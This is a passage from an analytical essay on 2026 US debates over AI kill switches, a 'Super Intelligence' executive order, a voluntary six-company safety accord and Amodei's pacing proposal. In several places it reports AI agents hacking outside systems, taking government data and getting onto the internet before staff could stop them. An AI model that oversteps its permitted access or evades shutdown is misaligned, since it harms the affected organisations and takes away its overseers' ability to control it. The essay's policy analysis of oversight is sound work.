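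Axios took this as a hint at kill-switch technology, which seems fair and fits his answer to Bartiromo. But "there should be" a switch implies that somebody still has to provide one, whereas if we will "always" have one, nobody needs to pass a law or fund it.

Trump was also picturing the easiest case, in which a person standing next to a misbehaving robot can see which machine to stop. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were software, and OpenAI did not know for a week that they were its own. He was obviously joking about the gear, and it would be unfair to treat the remark as a technical claim, but his confidence was premature. Ten days after the Axios report, another OpenAI agent got onto the internet, and the company took about two and a half hours to stop it. The technology publication TechSpot ran a headline saying that OpenAI's "kill switch failed".

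### The president as guardrail

On 14 September, Trump said he would be a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). He also claimed that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had backed him.

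In April, Trump left open who should be able to use an AI kill switch, but in September he came close to saying that he should. He did not cite the example from June, when his administration's letter to Anthropic led to two models going offline within hours.

But a president can't stop an incident he doesn't know about, and nobody could have told Trump about the July break-in in time. His legal authority to order a shutdown is also unsettled, and a statute would still apply after his term ends in January 2029.

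It is harder to say whether he had abandoned the April position. The Associated Press describes him as objecting to any efforts to limit AI. Taken literally, that would include a kill switch, an idea he had agreed with five months earlier. He was more likely thinking of the calls for a slowdown and of local opposition to data centres. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) quotes him telling reporters later that month that communities should oppose data centres only if they wanted to "end up being backwards and poor".

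A company can develop AI as fast as it likes and still keep an off switch, so Trump could have rejected a slowdown and supported a switch in the same statement. That support would have been useful to Senator John Kennedy, who tried to fast-track his kill-switch bill two days later. Instead, Republican senators heard Trump attack limits on AI in general.

### A new name for the same technology

Trump introduced the new name at the United Nations General Assembly in late September, arguing that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on his platform, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes and that the order cites no other consultation.

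Within about a week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new letters, reports, websites and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

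The new name covers exactly the technology that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The law defines this as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. That includes the most capable models, but also spam filters and software that recommends films. Under the order, agencies should call these simpler systems Super Intelligence in their reports too.

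The president's name for every AI system the government uses is also almost the same as "superintelligence", which usually has a much narrower meaning. Senator Bernie Sanders had used the word in that narrower sense on 23 September, six days before the president adopted the name, when he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI systems, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

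Courts can cope with this because a bill can define its own terms, but the effect on public debate may be worse. Reports of Kennedy's bill already differed on whether it covered "superintelligent" models or merely advanced ones, and a reader who knows that the government calls all AI super intelligence could reasonably conclude that the bill covered all AI. Wiley raises a related problem for businesses, whose compliance programmes, like state laws and international standards, still use the term "AI".

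The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the order as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". As Stanciuc summarises it, the objection was that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the change as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Both explanations may be right, since Trump had openly complained about the word "artificial" and was also trying to win over voters who were increasingly frightened of the technology. "Super intelligence" is an odd choice for reassuring voters, though, because people who fear AI use that term for what they fear most.

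One part of the order could eventually affect a kill-switch law. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, and the White House does not appear to have published a proposal by early December, although Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

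Congress could later impose duties on the systems that definition covers. If it covered only the most capable systems, lawmakers could use it to specify which models need an off switch. If Kratsios kept the current definition, a shutdown law based on it would apply to the prescription software that Rand Paul had worried about.

Wiley expects Kratsios to build on a speech he gave to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation, and described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses. Wiley's account of the speech does not mention stopping a system that is already running.

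Trump kept promoting the new name. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), an opinion article, says he "doubled down" on the order.

### What the six companies signed

The accord was separate from the executive order, according to the headline of Compton (2026), *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The two are easy to confuse because Trump signed both on the same day and both use the new name. Stanciuc describes the executives' signatures as part of the executive order, which would be very unusual because a president issues executive orders alone.

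The executives met Trump at the White House. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Trump signed as president. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the government test its models, did not sign.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution, in a way", and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A constitution is normally enforceable, but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, reports that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

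The text is one page long and, in Basu's words, "deliberately light-touch". The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing":

- internal controls, meant to ensure that the technology behaves as intended and that the company promptly resolves any problems;
- internal audits, in which the company reviews those controls itself;
- external auditors, who check that the controls and the monitoring work;
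- independent oversight at board level.

TechSpot reports that the auditors are also supposed to check that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording closely fits the July break-in, which suggests its writers had the summer's incidents in mind. Nextgov had also reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

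The fourth layer is the least clear. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it "board oversight", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes "board-level scrutiny". Both suggest a committee of each company's own directors. But TechSpot reports that Trump spoke of creating a board to oversee the safety of AI tools, without saying who its members would be. A new outside board would have only the powers that the companies or Congress gave it, whereas a committee of directors can dismiss a chief executive who ignores it.

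The promise to resolve problems promptly comes closest to a shutdown duty in these accounts. A company could resolve a problem by turning a model off or by adjusting a filter and leaving the model running.

| | The "Super Intelligence" order | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Federal agencies and the president's science adviser | The six companies that signed |
| What is shut off | Nothing | Nothing specified in the published accounts |
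| Who may order it | Nobody | Each company, as before |
| On what trigger | None | None reported; companies promise to resolve problems promptly |
| With what compulsion | Binds agencies as far as the law permits; no duty for companies | A moral obligation, in Trump's description; no reported penalty |

### Suppose an auditor finds a fault

Suppose that in January 2027 one of the six companies hires an outside auditor to examine its safety controls. The auditor stages an emergency and finds the staff need three hours to stop a group of misbehaving agents. The company's own reviewers had recorded the emergency stop as working because they had tested it on only one agent.

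This discovery would be useful because engineers could fix the fault before a real emergency, and directors could ask why the internal review had missed it. The accord does not appear to require such a drill, but an auditor who takes the promise about monitoring and control seriously might well run one.

Suppose the repair would take two months and delay an important product, and the chief executive goes ahead without it. The auditor can object and the directors can overrule the decision, but if they do not, nothing more has to happen. TechSpot found no mention of repercussions for a company that breaks the agreement, and reports that companies apparently choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings. The government and the public might never learn about the three hours. The company could also replace the auditor the following year with one who runs easier drills.

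The four layers resemble the way American public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of independent directors. As under the accord, those companies choose their own auditors. But the accord lacks the laws that make people take the accounting checks seriously. Public companies must be audited and publish the results, a federal oversight board inspects the audit firms, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

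California's SB 53, the kind of state AI law the administration has tried to limit, could supply some of that compulsion. If a company copied its White House promises into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, its moral obligation to keep them would become a legal one.

### The argument for self-policing

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. His remarks were a milder version of his Paris speech the year before. David Sacks wrote that, thanks to Trump's leadership, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Zuckerberg saw the agreement as a way to assure Americans that the technology was trustworthy, and Huang said "safety is how trust is earned".

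The best argument for the voluntary approach is speed. Kennedy's attempt to pass a modest bill had failed thirteen days earlier, and senators expected no legislation before the midterms. Trump got six competing companies to accept outside auditing in a single afternoon, though no federal law required it, and an auditor can start work while Congress debates definitions. A company's engineers also know far more about their systems than the officials who would write the rules.

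The accord also did not rule out legislation. Basu notes that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. Making them binding on private companies would require a new law from Congress or authority under an existing statute, though agencies could write some of them into their own contracts with AI suppliers.

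According to Basu, The New York Times reported the same day, while Altman was presenting new products at an OpenAI conference, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, self-policing failed at OpenAI because executives did not act on what their own staff told them. Two of the accord's four layers consist of more people inside the company telling the leadership about problems. The outside auditors and the board could help because they depend less on the executives they are judging, but only if they are willing to challenge them.

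The companies also had large sums at stake. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. In the leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An executive who has told investors about both the potential valuation and the risks has a strong reason to hope that an ambiguous alarm is false. Money was not the only consideration, since Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But that was one company's choice, and OpenAI could reverse it.

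Trump then gave the subject to senior officials. On 4 October, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence would head a new group including Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent had arranged the April meeting with bank chiefs that led to Bartiromo's question, so he already knew the original problem well. The group can share warnings between agencies and decide who responds to an incident, but its members would still have to rely on their departments' existing powers to shut down a private company's model.

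### Amodei's plan and Sacks's reply

Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development and a "MAGA bogeyman". Amodei signed the accord, but told reporters that it was only "a start".

In November, Amodei proposed a law for the companies that develop the most capable models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause in AI development.

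The waiting period addresses the danger of self-improving AI that Kennedy had raised in the Senate. It would give evaluators two or three months to study a model before it began influencing the design of another. A kill switch helps after a system has started to misbehave, whereas Amodei mainly wanted to stop companies from building systems they could not control. The two ideas are compatible. A kill switch needs outsiders who know what is running inside the laboratories, and his plan would provide them.

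Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A large company can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can, so it may welcome rules that keep competitors out. Sacks had made a similar argument in May, when he warned Trump that voluntary testing would turn into licensing.

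The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic would be helping to write the rules for its own market, but the details of the plan fit it less well. A wait after each major advance hurts the leading company most and gives the others time to catch up. If Anthropic was thinking only of its profits, it also had good reason not to request a government power to block training, because the Pentagon had punished it in February and the Commerce Department had taken its best models offline in June. Whether small companies would suffer depends on the threshold Congress set, and one like the House bill's $500 million in annual revenue would exempt most of them.

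Sacks had praised the companies in September for accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei was proposing that the government be able to enforce that responsibility.
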